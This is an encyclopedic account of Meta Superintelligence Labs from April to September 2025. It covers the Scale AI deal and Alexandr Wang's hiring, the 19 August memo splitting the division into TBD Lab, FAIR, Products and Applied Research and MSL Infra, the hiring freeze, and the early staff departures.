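# Meta Superintelligence Labs: the August 2025 split into four groups and the hiring freeze

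## Meta's AI division before the split, April to mid-August 2025

On 19 August 2025 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told staff in a memo that Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) would split into four groups. The division, then seven weeks old, holds all of Meta's AI research, model and product teams. On 20 August the Wall Street Journal reported that MSL had frozen hiring.

A large language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots and AI assistants run on such models. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the network learns general patterns from that text. In post-training, developers use examples, feedback and practice problems to make the model follow instructions and work through tasks. A developer that releases open weights lets anyone download the numbers the network has learned and run or modify the model. Meta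 did this with Llama, its family of models.

Superintelligence would be AI that surpasses humans in nearly every intellectual field. Goldman (2025) notes in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* that the term has no agreed formal definition, but usually means something beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly human-level ability across a wide range of work. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defined superintelligence as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way" on the company's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). Meta's stated aim is "personal superintelligence", which individual users would direct towards their own goals.

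### Llama 4, Behemoth and a phone call

Meta released the first Llama 4 models in April 2025, and they disappointed. Fortune reported that critics accused the company of publishing misleading benchmark figures that made the models look more competitive than they were. Meta also had no "reasoning" model, one that works through a problem in steps before it answers, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba all had one.

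Meta's chief technology officer told Big Technology in July 2026 that by the time of Llama 4, Meta had none of the exploratory "pathfinding" research that other labs had kept going. As a result, the executive said, Meta fell behind on reasoning and on mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes any given input. The executive also said the disappointment with Llama 4 led Zuckerberg to treat AI as the foundation of the whole company rather than one bet among many. The executive was speaking in hindsight and had a newer, better-received model to talk about, but the admission is unusually direct.

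In April, Meta previewed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, as "one of the smartest LLMs in the world". It had 288 billion active parameters (the learned numbers that the model uses on any one input), and Meta also built it to teach other models (Crouse, 2025, *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*). The planned release slipped from April to June, and in mid-May the Wall Street Journal reported a further delay to the autumn or later. Engineers had struggled to improve the model enough. Senior executives were frustrated with the Llama 4 team and blamed it for the lack of progress, according to the Journal's account, quoted in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025). Meta did not comment, and it had never publicly committed to a release date.

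In May 2025, the claim that Meta's leadership had lost confidence in its own model team rested on leaks. Zuckerberg has since said much the same on the record. He told the newsletter Sources, in *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, that he didn't feel Meta was on the trajectory it needed to reach the frontier, so he decided to "take a step back and build a new lab".

By then Zuckerberg had already asked several people for advice, including Wang, who at the time ran Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data to AI developers. In April 2025, shortly after the Llama 4 launch, Wang was in a staff meeting when Zuckerberg messaged him on WhatsApp to ask for a call. Zuckerberg remembers the call lasting about 44 minutes. Two days later, Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. The two men told this story in October 2026 in *Muse Wonder*, an episode of Stripe cofounder John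 Collison's podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), and *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) recounts it.

Zuckerberg recalled two principles from it. The first was "talent density", the idea that a frontier lab can be small if it has a high concentration of very good people. The second was a willingness to start from scratch. He said he was prepared to rebuild the team and needed someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs.

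This account calls for some caution because Wang's memo is not public, nobody else has confirmed the details, and the two men gave it eighteen months later, in the week they launched a new flagship model. But the idea does appear in documents from the time. Zuckerberg used the phrase "talent-dense" in his staff memo of 30 June 2025 and explained the reasoning to investors on the July earnings call. He said hundreds or thousands of people can usefully work on Instagram's recommendation systems because no single researcher needs to understand the whole. For research on superintelligence, he wanted "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head".

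### Three teams in May

Meta's AI organisation in the spring of 2025 was nothing like that, and its first attempt at a remedy was conventional. On 27 May Chris Cox, the chief product officer, sent staff a memo that broke one large organisation into two. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) gives the details from the memo itself:

- **AI products**, under Connor Hayes, took the Meta AI assistant, the company's AI Studio and the AI features inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.
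- **AGI Foundations**, under Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel, took the Llama models and the work on reasoning, multimedia and voice.

FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), the long-term research lab Meta founded in 2013, stayed outside the new structure but lost one multimedia team to AGI Foundations. Including FAIR, there were three teams. Rob Fergus had just taken over FAIR from Joelle Pineau. He had cofounded the lab with Yann LeCun, later left for Google, and returned in May after five years away. LeCun remained Meta's chief AI scientist.

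Cox wrote that the aim was to give each team "more ownership" and fewer dependencies on the others. Meta hoped smaller teams would ship products faster. No executive left and nobody lost a job in the reorganization. Axios pointed out that Meta had reshuffled its AI teams in 2023 for much the same purpose, and that researchers were leaving anyway, some for the French startup Mistral.

If the April call happened when the two men say it did, Zuckerberg was already well into his conversations with Wang when staff read about the Cox structure, so the structure was close to obsolete by then. Wang's August memo dissolved AGI Foundations after twelve weeks.

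### The Scale AI deal

On 12 June Meta announced a "strategic partnership and investment" with Scale. Under the deal, Meta invested $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the company, and Wang left to join a Meta team working on superintelligence (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*). A small group of other Scale employees went too. Wang kept a seat on Scale's board, and Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive.

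Scale said the deal valued it at more than $29 billion, which is consistent with Meta paying $14.3 billion for 49 percent. Sources told Axios for *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) that the price was about $15 billion in cash and that the stake was non-voting. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, later told investors that the company had made $15.1 billion of such equity investments in the quarter, including Scale, so the actual price cannot be much higher than the announced $14.3 billion.

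The deal took five to six weeks from the first call, according to 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), the Chinese version of another interview with Wang. That fits a first call in April only if the call came at the very end of the month or Wang was counting to an informal agreement rather than the announcement. Small discrepancies like this are to be expected when people reconstruct dates from memory.

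Scale's business was human labor. It hired workers to draw boxes around pedestrians in street photos for self-driving cars, and later to help developers refine and test language models. Its customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Meta could have kept buying those services without owning half the company. O'Brien compares the deal to ones in which Microsoft took the leaders of Inflection, Google those of Character.AI and Amazon those of Adept, without formally acquiring the startups. On that reading, Meta paid mainly for Wang, which fits what happened next.

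Still, Wang was a surprising choice. He had cofounded Scale at 19 and dropped out of MIT. Goldman observed that Meta was putting someone who is not a computer scientist in charge of all its AI work, and that this might be unpopular with its many AI scientists, a good number of whom had already left.

### The memo of 30 June

Zuckerberg announced the new division to staff on 30 June, in a memo that Fortune obtained and printed in full. The memo is the best single document on what MSL was at the start. Zuckerberg wrote that the division included "all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams", plus a new lab to develop the next generation of models. All three teams from May therefore continued as parts of MSL.

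Wang became chief AI officer and head of MSL. Nat Friedman, an investor who had run the code-hosting site GitHub for Microsoft, joined to "partner with Alex to lead MSL" and took charge of AI products and applied research. He had sat on an advisory group at Meta for the previous year. His role overlapped with that of Hayes, who already ran AI products, and Zuckerberg wrote only that the two would work out Friedman's role between them. Hayes moved to run Threads, Meta's rival to X, before the August split.

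In the memo, Zuckerberg committed Meta to developing two lines of models. Work on Llama 4.1 and 4.2 would continue, because Llama powered the Meta AI assistant, which had a billion monthly users. "In parallel", the new lab would start on models meant to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". Zuckerberg added that he would ask several people from the existing teams to join the lab. This implied that the company's most ambitious model would come from outside AGI Foundations, and that most of the people there would not work on it.

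Zuckerberg also named eleven recruits, with a line on each.

| Recruit | Background, as Zuckerberg described it |
|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI: reinforcement learning for reasoning, the o-series models |
| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI: GPT-4o's voice mode, o4-mini, multimodal post-training |
| Huiwen Chang | GPT-4o's image generation; earlier at Google Research |
| Ji Lin | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and other OpenAI models |
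| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI: GPT-4o, o3 and others; led a post-training group |
| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI: o3, GPT-4.1, head of the perception team; earlier on Google's Gemini |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI: ChatGPT, GPT-4, o3, head of synthetic data |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic: inference (running trained models efficiently); before that, 11 years at Meta |
| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind: technical lead for Gemini's pre-training |
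| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind: post-training, coding and reasoning for Gemini |
| Johan Schalkwyk | Sesame, a voice AI startup; formerly a Google Fellow |

Seven of the eleven had worked on OpenAI's models. Several had built reasoning models, which the Llama family lacked. These are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeds. By the July earnings call, Zhao was the new lab's chief scientist.

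### The recruiting campaign and its price

Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself. Bloomberg reported that he hosted researchers at his homes in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto. According to the Wall Street Journal, one researcher thought his message was a hoax and didn't answer for days. Fortune reported that he also tried and failed to buy Safe Superintelligence, the startup of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the AI search company Perplexity. Daniel Gross, who had run Safe Superintelligence, then joined Meta.

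Meta's recruiting affected OpenAI most. Four OpenAI researchers (Yu, Bi, Zhao and Ren) signed with Meta on Friday 27 June, according to people with knowledge of the matter in a Bloomberg report that Fortune carried. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, compared the losses to a home break-in, and the company began to rework its pay to keep people. By 20 August, Meta had hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers, according to the Wall Street Journal.

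How much Meta paid its recruits is much less certain than how many it hired. The best-known figure, $100 million, has been used to describe different kinds of pay. Fortune traces it to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who spoke of signing bonuses of up to that amount. Altman was not a neutral source, since his company was losing the staff. Goldman wrote of "rumored $100 million compensation offers", which is a very different claim, because a signing bonus is paid for joining, while a compensation package can be spread over years and depend on the share price. The New York Times later reported that offers to staff at OpenAI and Google ranged from $1 million to $100 million. Meta disputed the reported figures.

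Meta's own evidence is indirect but more reliable than the rumors. Li told investors in July that employee compensation would be the second-largest driver of cost growth in 2026, after infrastructure, partly because Meta would be paying the AI staff it hired in 2025 for a full year. This confirms that the hiring campaign was expensive, but not how much any one person received.

Meta's pitch to researchers included computing power as well as money. Palazzolo reported in *Zuckerberg Says His AI Will Solve ‘Simpler Things’ Than Its Rivals* that Zuckerberg implied Meta could offer more computing power per researcher than rivals such as OpenAI, which were sometimes short of chips. He made the same case to investors. It is also an argument for keeping the group small, since each additional researcher reduces the others' share.

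### Third reorganisation or fourth?

MSL in July 2025 therefore held two things that did not sit easily together: a small, costly new lab, and an inherited AI workforce that the New York Times put in the thousands. On 15 August The Information reported, from three people familiar with the matter, that Meta planned to reorganise again. The main changes of 2025 ran as follows:

- **27 May:** Cox divides the AI organisation into AI products and AGI Foundations, with FAIR separate.
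- **30 June:** Zuckerberg puts all three teams under MSL and adds a new lab.
- **19 August:** Wang divides MSL into four groups and dissolves AGI Foundations.
- **22 October:** Meta cuts several hundred AI jobs while its new lab goes on hiring, as reported in Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025).

The August restructuring is third on this list, and all three changes fall within twelve weeks. ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups* also describes it as the third in three months. The Information called it the fourth in six months, a period that goes back to February and so could include one more event. The most likely candidates are the change of leadership at FAIR in the spring and the superintelligence team that Wang came to join in June, if one counts that separately from the launch of MSL.

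"Fourth" became the more common number, mostly because outlets repeated it. Reuters, in *Meta plans fourth AI restructuring in six months, report says* (2025), and Capital Brief, in *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring*, both credit it to The Information, so these are not three independent counts. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Meta Restructures AI Group Again in Pursuit of Superintelligence* (2025) uses "again" and gives no number.

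## The memo of 19 August 2025 and the four groups it created

The Information correctly reported the outline of the split four days before the memo. Two of its three sources described the four groups: a products team, an infrastructure team, FAIR and a new lab. People at Meta were already calling the new lab TBD Lab, for "to be determined". It was almost certainly the unnamed lab Zuckerberg had announced in June.

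Wang emailed his memo on Tuesday 19 August, and Bloomberg had a copy almost at once. Its story on Bloomberg Law is timestamped 4:33 p.m. UTC (9:33 a.m. in California). The New York Times reported the same day, citing two people with knowledge of the situation, that Meta was also considering shrinking its AI division and using other companies' models. Business Insider published the text of the memo.

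Meta did not respond when Fortune asked it to confirm that text (Goldman, 2025, *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*). The wording is still well supported, since Bloomberg and The Verge each read the memo and their accounts agree. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone also acknowledged the reorganisation publicly in a post on X, calling the news "mundane" and describing "a structure for our new superintelligence efforts" (Field, 2025, *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, The Verge).

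### Wang's reasons

In a passage that ETCentric takes from Bloomberg, Wang wrote that "superintelligence is coming" and that taking it seriously meant organising around "research, product and infra". He expected the new structure to "accelerate" the work. In *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*, an article for the technology site Built In, Glover (2025) quotes Wang's concession that "org changes can be disruptive". But Wang argued that getting the structure right now would bring "more velocity over the long term".

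Wang explains little about the reasons for the change in the passages these outlets quote. He doesn't mention Llama 4 there or say what was wrong with the structure Cox had set up in May. The groups themselves are a better indication of what he wanted to change.

### The four groups

Wang named three areas but created four groups, because he divided research between TBD Lab and FAIR.

He described **TBD Lab** as "a small team focused on training and scaling large models to achieve superintelligence". It would handle pre-training, reasoning and post-training, and would explore new directions "such as an omni model". He didn't define "omni model", but Glover guesses it means a multimodal system, one that handles text, images, sound and other data together, which would suit the people Meta had just hired. Capital Brief reported that The Information expected five recent recruits to take lead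 roles in the lab. Four of them (Jack Rae, Jiahui Yu, Hongyu Ren and Pei Sun) were on Zuckerberg's June list, and the fifth, Ruoming Pang, came from Apple.

Bloomberg reported that TBD Lab also took charge of Llama, including the tools behind the Meta AI assistant. If so, the lab controlled both model lines that Zuckerberg had planned in June.

**FAIR** kept Rob Fergus as its head and Yann LeCun as its chief scientist. According to ETCentric, Fergus handled operations and LeCun handled long-term research. But the lab's purpose changed. Wang wrote that FAIR would be "an innovation engine for MSL", and that Meta would aim to "integrate and scale" many of the lab's ideas and projects in TBD Lab's larger model runs. A run is one complete training of a model, and a large one can use thousands of chips for weeks.

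**Products and Applied Research** went to Nat Friedman. The Times's two sources said Daniel Gross would lead the development of new AI features with him. Wang wanted to bring "product-focused research efforts closer to product development", and to do so he gave the group six existing teams from an organisation he called AI Tech: Assistant, Voice, Media, Trust, Embodiment and Developer. (Embodiment usually means AI that controls a physical or virtual body, though Wang did not define it.)

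This partly reversed the division made in May. Axios reported at the time that Cox had put the assistant under AI products, and voice and multimedia under AGI Foundations with the Llama models. If the Voice and Media teams in Wang's list are the same ones, they were now in the same group as the assistant they were meant to improve, and in a different group from the core work on language models.

The quoted parts of the mandates include no group for safety research. The closest is the Trust team, which Wang placed under products. In consumer technology companies, "trust" usually covers abuse, harmful content and user protection, rather than research into whether a powerful model will behave as its developers intend. It is unclear from the quoted passages whether TBD Lab or FAIR had its own safety researchers.

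**MSL Infra** went to Aparna Ramani, a vice president who already ran Meta's AI, data and developer infrastructure. Wang asked the group for "optimized GPU clusters", data infrastructure, developer tools and "comprehensive environments". GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that do most of the computation in training. Wang probably used "environments" to mean the simulated settings in which models practise tasks during reinforcement learning. The group was to support AI development "across Meta", including teams outside MSL.

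### From FAIR to the products

Together, the groups' mandates form a pipeline. FAIR finds new methods, TBD Lab tries the promising ones at scale in its training runs, and Friedman's group builds the resulting models into Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and the assistant. MSL Infra supplies all three with computing power and tools. Wang himself described the step from FAIR to TBD Lab. The step from models to products comes mostly from Bloomberg's description of Friedman's group, which Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence* summarises.

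FAIR had the most to adjust to. Its staff published their research, had independence closer to a university's than a product company's, and had passed relatively little of their work to Meta's other AI teams, according to The American Bazaar, which follows Business Insider's report. Glover calls the new role a major shift. A FAIR researcher who could once treat a good paper as a finished result would now have reason to ask whether TBD Lab could use it.

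It was unclear how much this would constrain FAIR. Wang wrote of an "aim" to use "many" of FAIR's ideas, which is a loose commitment, and in the quoted passage he didn't say who would choose them. Bloomberg reported that FAIR would continue long-term projects and basic science. A lab can do that work and also supply ideas to TBD Lab, but both draw on the same people and chips, and TBD Lab had the more urgent task. FAIR's independence had also begun to shrink before the memo. In July, Wagner (2025) reported in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* that LeCun would report to Wang, citing a person familiar with the matter.

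### Outside models and a smaller division

At the start, Friedman's group needed good models to build on, but TBD Lab had not yet released any and the Llama 4 models had disappointed. According to the Times, Meta's new AI leaders might build on outside open models or license closed ones from other companies. Some of Meta's products would then run on a competitor's work, after the company had spent years promoting Llama.

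The Times also reported that Meta would abandon Behemoth, the delayed Llama 4 model, after disappointing tests, and that Wang and the researchers around him would start again. According to Glover's account of the report, they were considering a closed model, whose weights Meta would not release. None of this appears in the quoted parts of the memo, so these claims depend on the paper's unnamed sources.

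OODA Loop's *Mark Zuckerberg Shakes Up Meta’s A.I. Efforts, Again* includes the part of the Times report about possible cuts. Meta was "looking at downsizing the A.I. division overall" because it had grown so large, and could either eliminate jobs or move staff to other parts of the company. The newspaper's sources stressed that the discussions were fluid and that nobody had made a final decision. They also expected some executives to leave.

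PC Gamer's *Looks like AI could be the new Metaverse* dropped those qualifications and said that Meta's AI division "will be" downsized. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the reorganisation involved no layoffs. This is compatible with the Times's report, because Bloomberg's source was describing the change Wang had just made and the Times's sources were describing something Meta might do later. The Times's sources were well informed. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from MSL but spared TBD Lab, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025).

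### The end of AGI Foundations

Wang dissolved AGI Foundations and distributed its staff among the other groups. Field says only that they were moving into "one of the teams above". Glover lists the destinations as products, infrastructure and FAIR, and doesn't mention TBD Lab. If that list is complete, the people who had built Llama would not, as a group, build its successor. Some may still have joined TBD Lab individually, since Zuckerberg had said in June that he would invite some of them.

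Glover connects the decision to executives' criticism of AGI Foundations after the lukewarm reception of Llama 4. But the first Llama 4 models came out before AGI Foundations existed. The team inherited the blame for that launch from Meta's older generative AI organisation, along with its people and the unfinished Behemoth model.

Its two leaders, Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel, moved to "strategic MSL initiatives" and would report to Wang, according to Bloomberg's account of the memo. Bloomberg did not specify the initiatives. Connor Hayes, who had led AI products in the May structure, had already moved to Threads, and Friedman now led that area alone. Of the four people who ran Meta's AI teams at the end of May, only Fergus still had the same job by the end of August.

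### Who reported to whom

Friedman's position also changed, at least on paper. In June Zuckerberg had written that Friedman would partner with Wang to lead MSL, but in August Wang wrote that Friedman would report to him. Glover found this notable, and it looks like a step down from joint leadership.

The change may have been smaller than it looks. Even in June, only Wang had the title of chief AI officer, and Friedman's area, products and applied research, was the same in both memos. The June memo left unclear whether "partner" meant an equal or a senior deputy, and the August memo settled that. The two men also already knew each other. Friedman was a longtime investor in Scale and had cohosted a security summit for the company in 2023, as Goldman reported in June.

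Zhao's position is harder to establish, and reports of it differed even before the memo. Zuckerberg named him chief scientist on 25 July in a post quoted in Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg details Meta's superintelligence plans* (2025), writing that Zhao would decide what the new lab researched, "working directly with me and Alex". Wagner wrote for Bloomberg that Zhao would report to Wang, but according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT and reasoning model expert becomes Chief Scientist at Meta’s Superintelligence Labs*, he would report to Zuckerberg. Reports in August also differed on who ran TBD Lab and on Frenkel.

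| Account | Head of TBD Lab | Zhao reports to | Frenkel's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, through Outlook Business and Wagner | Wang | Wang (July report) | "Strategic MSL initiatives" |
| Business Insider, through The American Bazaar | Zhao | Not stated in the memo | Not covered |
| Goldman, August | Zhao, as head of the research team | Wang | Not covered |
| Glover | Wang | Not stated in the memo | Joint head of MSL Infra |

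Wang most likely managed TBD Lab while Zhao directed its science. That fits Zuckerberg's description of Zhao's job and would explain why reporters who read the same email named different leaders. Bloomberg's version, which put Wang in charge, was more widely repeated, but the outlets repeating it were summarising Bloomberg, so they aren't independent evidence.

It is less certain whether Zhao reported to Wang. Both The American Bazaar and Glover observe that he was the only leader whom Wang did not describe as reporting to him. The omission could mean that Zhao answered to Zuckerberg, or equally that Wang saw no need to restate an arrangement from the month before. Wagner's explicit statement deserves more weight than an omission from the email, and Goldman's August article agrees with it. The Decoder may have read a reporting line into "working directly with me", although that phrase covers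 Wang as well.

Frenkel's exact post remains uncertain. Bloomberg named Ramani alone as head of MSL Infra, and only Glover says Frenkel ran it with her. The accounts don't necessarily conflict, since running the group with Ramani could have been his strategic initiative. Al-Dahle doesn't head any group in either version.

### Was the reshuffling a problem?

The repeated reorganisations were easy to criticise. Someone who worked on Llama in early May had moved into AGI Foundations by the end of that month, into MSL at the end of June, and out of AGI Foundations in August. Each change can bring a new manager and new priorities, and people spend time finding out what their job is. Glover adds that most of Meta's main competitors had kept their organisations far more stable, and doubts that more reshuffling would put Meta at the front of the field.

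Two analysts who spoke to Goldman for Fortune were calmer. Daniel Newman, chief executive of the research firm Futurum Group, said "of course there is some concern", since OpenAI, xAI and Google kept improving their models while Llama had "seemingly stalled". But he was more worried about Meta's progress than its organisation chart. He expected the team to need "a period of acclimation" after the hiring spree before it could produce more competitive models. He added that Meta depends less on research than its rivals, because it can use AI to keep people on its apps and sell more advertising. A bad quarter for the research teams would therefore hurt Meta less than it would hurt a company whose only product is a model.

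Mike Proulx of Forrester, another research firm, was not worried about the upheaval. He told Goldman that in a technology race moving this fast, "there's inevitably going to be a lot of pivoting". He agreed that Meta was behind, and thought a focus on superintelligence would give the company a common goal. He cared most about whether the team now had what it needed to deliver.

Other analysts liked the new structure for somewhat different reasons from Alexandr Wang, who had presented it as a way to reach superintelligence sooner. R "Ray" Wang of Constellation Research said in TechTarget's *Meta restructures AI division aiming for superintelligence* that Meta had been "doing random AI projects for a while" and would now streamline each group. He based this on what people inside the company were saying, which is secondhand but more than most commentators had. Mark Beccue of Omdia thought the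 change looked like "refocusing the effort toward revenue generation".

Proulx's defence fits the creation of a new lab in June, which was a pivot, better than it fits the August memo. The memo mostly settled what June had left open: what to call the new lab, how Friedman's job related to everyone else's, and what to do with an existing model team that had lost its main task. Stone's description of the August changes as a structure for a division that had just taken on many new people is self-serving but fairly accurate. If August was the second half of the June reorganisation, the pace looks less erratic, but it also suggests that Zuckerberg launched MSL before anyone had worked out how it would run.

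The structure carried a risk because it put so many of the most expensive recruits in one small group. Fortune (2025) cited a 2011 study of Wall Street research teams in the journal *Organization Science*, which found a tipping point beyond which additional star performers made results slightly worse. The finding may not apply to model developers, who share one enormous training run and can't easily work apart. Still, it is some evidence against the assumption behind Zuckerberg's "talent density", that a team gets better with every star who joins it.

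The new structure could not remove every obstacle to better models. Chirag Shah, an information scientist at the University of Washington, told TechTarget that developers were running short of training data and that companies such as Reddit were restricting access to theirs. Meta would have to improve its models without simply relying on more data. Wang's plan gave that work to FAIR and TBD Lab jointly, so progress depended largely on whether the two could cooperate.

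The Times's sources thought this reorganisation was "likely to be the final one for some time". In March 2026 Meta created a separate applied AI engineering organisation under Maher Saba, who reported to the chief technology officer rather than Wang, according to Fortune (2026). By then the four-group structure had lasted about seven months, more than twice as long as AGI Foundations.

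## The hiring freeze and the first departures, August and September 2025

The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported the freeze late on Wednesday 20 August, the day after Wang's memo on the four groups. MSL had stopped hiring from outside, except with Wang's permission, and its staff could no longer move between teams within the division. Nobody had told staff how long the freeze would last.

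A Meta spokesperson confirmed the freeze to the Journal, but the quoted statement doesn't mention transfers. Only the unnamed sources reported the ban on moving between teams.

According to the Journal, the freeze took effect the week before its report, so probably between 11 and 15 August. MSL therefore stopped hiring in the same week that The Information reported the planned split, before Wang told staff about the four groups.

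The reorganization is the most plausible reason for the ban on transfers. Executives who are about to sort several thousand people into new groups don't want them changing teams in the meantime. Transfers also add nobody to the payroll, so saving money alone would have been little reason to ban them.

### The freeze memo

Meta wrote in an internal memo about the freeze that it was "temporarily pausing hiring across all MSL teams", except for "business critical roles". Bloomberg saw the memo, and TipRanks quoted this passage from Bloomberg. The memo went to hiring managers, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Snags Another Senior Apple AI Exec for Superintelligence Labs*.

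Field later quoted more of the memo in The Verge. Meta was starting to plan its 2026 budget after "such significant change and growth" in the division. The pause would let leaders "thoughtfully plan our 2026 headcount growth". Wang's staff would meet weekly to consider business-critical hires "on a case by case basis".

The memo makes the freeze sound milder than the Journal's article did. A weekly meeting suggests Wang expected regular requests and meant to approve some. Managers were also told to expect growth in 2026. But the two accounts are consistent on the terms. Hiring stopped by default, and Wang or the people around him could make exceptions.

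### Why Meta stopped hiring

Meta called the freeze "basic organizational planning", saying it needed a structure for its superintelligence work after bringing in new people and was doing its yearly budgeting. It emailed almost the same words to Reuters, whose report Dawn published as *Meta freezes AI hiring, calls it ‘basic organisational planning’* (2025).

Andy Stone, the Meta spokesperson who called the news "mundane", wrote on X that the freeze was "a temporary pause on some hiring". Bloomberg reported on his post by the evening of 20 August, California time, in *Meta Says Temporarily Paused Some Hiring at AI Unit for Planning* (Sofia, 2025). Stone's "some" understates the freeze, since the memo covered every team in MSL and allowed hiring only as an exception.

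Meta gave its hiring managers the same reasons for the freeze that it gave the press, which supports its explanation. This isn't conclusive, because Meta's memos leaked so fast that summer that whoever wrote the one to managers could expect reporters to read it. Meta also told managers that many of its departments had paused hiring in this way over the previous two years. If so, the freeze was less unusual than the headlines implied. Meta cited both yearly budgeting and the coming reorganisation, and of these only the reorganisation explains the ban on transfers.

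Wang replied more combatively, writing on X that Meta was "truly only investing more and more" in MSL and that any reporting to the contrary was "clearly mistaken", according to The American Bazaar. The Journal had reported a hiring freeze, which Meta confirmed, not a cut in investment. Wang's claim was probably true, but it didn't contradict the Journal's story, because a company can hold its headcount steady and still spend more on chips, data centers and a few very expensive researchers. Meta had just told investors to expect spending of $66 billion to $72 billion in 2025 and more in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s Already Bleeding AI Talent Two Months Into Hiring Spree*.

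Other explanations came from outside the company. Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley warned on 18 August about the fast-rising pay in shares that Meta and Google were offering to attract AI staff. Paying people in new shares makes each existing share a smaller part of the company. Companies often offset this by buying shares back, which also returns cash to investors. The analysts feared that the pay would leave Meta and Google less able to buy back shares. They wrote that the spending might lead to valuable breakthroughs, or "could dilute shareholder value without any clear innovation gains".

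The Morgan Stanley note could not have caused the freeze, because it appeared on a Monday and the freeze had begun the week before. The Journal mentioned the note in its report on the freeze, and other outlets repeated it, which made investor pressure look like the cause. The concern about pay was older than the note. In July, Susan Li had already told investors that pay would be one of the biggest sources of cost growth in 2026, and executives planning the next year's headcount would have known this without the note.

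The idea that Meta was reacting to an AI bubble is weaker still. At a dinner with reporters in San Francisco, Sam Altman said that investors were overexcited about AI and compared the mood to the dot-com boom. The Verge published the remark on Friday 15 August, and by the time Quartz published *Meta said to be pausing its very expensive AI hiring spree*, the Nasdaq Composite index had fallen 2.68 percent. Quartz noted that the freeze came days after the remark. The news of the freeze did, but the freeze itself began no later than the week of the remark, before share prices fell.

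Investors were probably reacting to Meta at least as much as they were influencing it. Axios' *Wall Street faces an AI reality check from Meta* (2025) linked the worst two-day drop in Meta's shares since April to reports that the company might shrink its AI division. On 20 August the shares fell by more than 2 percent but recovered most of that by the close, according to Fortune (2025).

The bubble story still spread. Tangermann's *Meta Freezes AI Hiring as Fear Spreads* presented the freeze alongside the market's fears and blamed part of Meta's trouble on a "disastrous April release" of Behemoth, although Meta had previewed the model but never released it.

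Planning is the best-supported explanation for the freeze, but it could have included planning for job cuts. The New York Times's sources said that same week that Meta was considering a smaller AI division, and a company deciding which jobs to cut has an obvious reason to stop filling them. The October job cuts, which spared TBD Lab, make this more likely. Meta may have been planning to expand one part of MSL and shrink the rest, which would make both the memo and the leaks accurate.

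### Hiring during the freeze

The first known exception to the freeze was Frank Chu, who led teams at Apple working on cloud infrastructure, model training and search. Bloomberg reported the hire within about a day of the Journal's report. Chu was the sixth member of Apple's AI staff to leave for Meta in seven weeks, according to 9to5Mac's *Meta poaches yet another AI researcher from Apple* (2025).

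Chu was to join MSL Infra. At Apple he had been in charge of running large language models on the company's servers, so Meta could plausibly have called his new role business critical. Meta may also have made the offer before the freeze began, in which case his hiring is little evidence of how strictly Wang's staff applied the rule.

By late September Meta had recruited another senior OpenAI researcher, Yang Song, who had led OpenAI's strategic explorations team and done early work on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Song joined MSL as research principal and reported to Zhao, according to *Meta hires OpenAI’s Yang Song for MSL research role* (Çıtak, 2025). On 22 October Axios reported that Meta was still hiring for TBD Lab and had just recruited Ananya Kumar, another OpenAI research scientist.

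Meta never gave an end date for the freeze, and it is unclear when it ended or whether Meta ever formally lifted it. The weekly review allowed TBD Lab to keep hiring while the freeze was in place. All three of these recruits were specialists from a rival's AI teams. The freeze may have lasted much longer for ordinary engineering or product jobs in MSL than for researchers whom Wang wanted.

### How many people left?

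In the last week of August, news coverage shifted from Meta's hiring freeze to staff departures. Reports put the number of departures at one, three or eight, and each figure was defensible because the reports counted different groups.

| Who left | Connection to Meta's AI work |
|---|---|
| Ethan Knight | Joined TBD Lab and left in less than a month for OpenAI, a former employer |
| Avi Verma | Recruited from OpenAI and returned there; never started in TBD Lab, according to Meta |
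| Rishabh Agarwal | At Meta since April; never started in TBD Lab, according to Meta |
| Chaya Nayak | Director of product management for generative AI; left for OpenAI after almost nine years |
| Rohan Varma | Worked in the wider division |
| Bert Maher | Left for Anthropic after twelve years |
| Tony Liu | Managed teams working on GPU infrastructure; more than eight years at Meta |
| At least three unnamed staff | Members of AGI Foundations |

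Meta spokesperson Dave Arnold told Field that Knight was the only active member of TBD Lab to have left. Wired counted at least three researchers who had resigned from the superintelligence lab: Knight, Verma and Agarwal. Business Insider counted at least eight departures across MSL, including engineers and a senior product leader.

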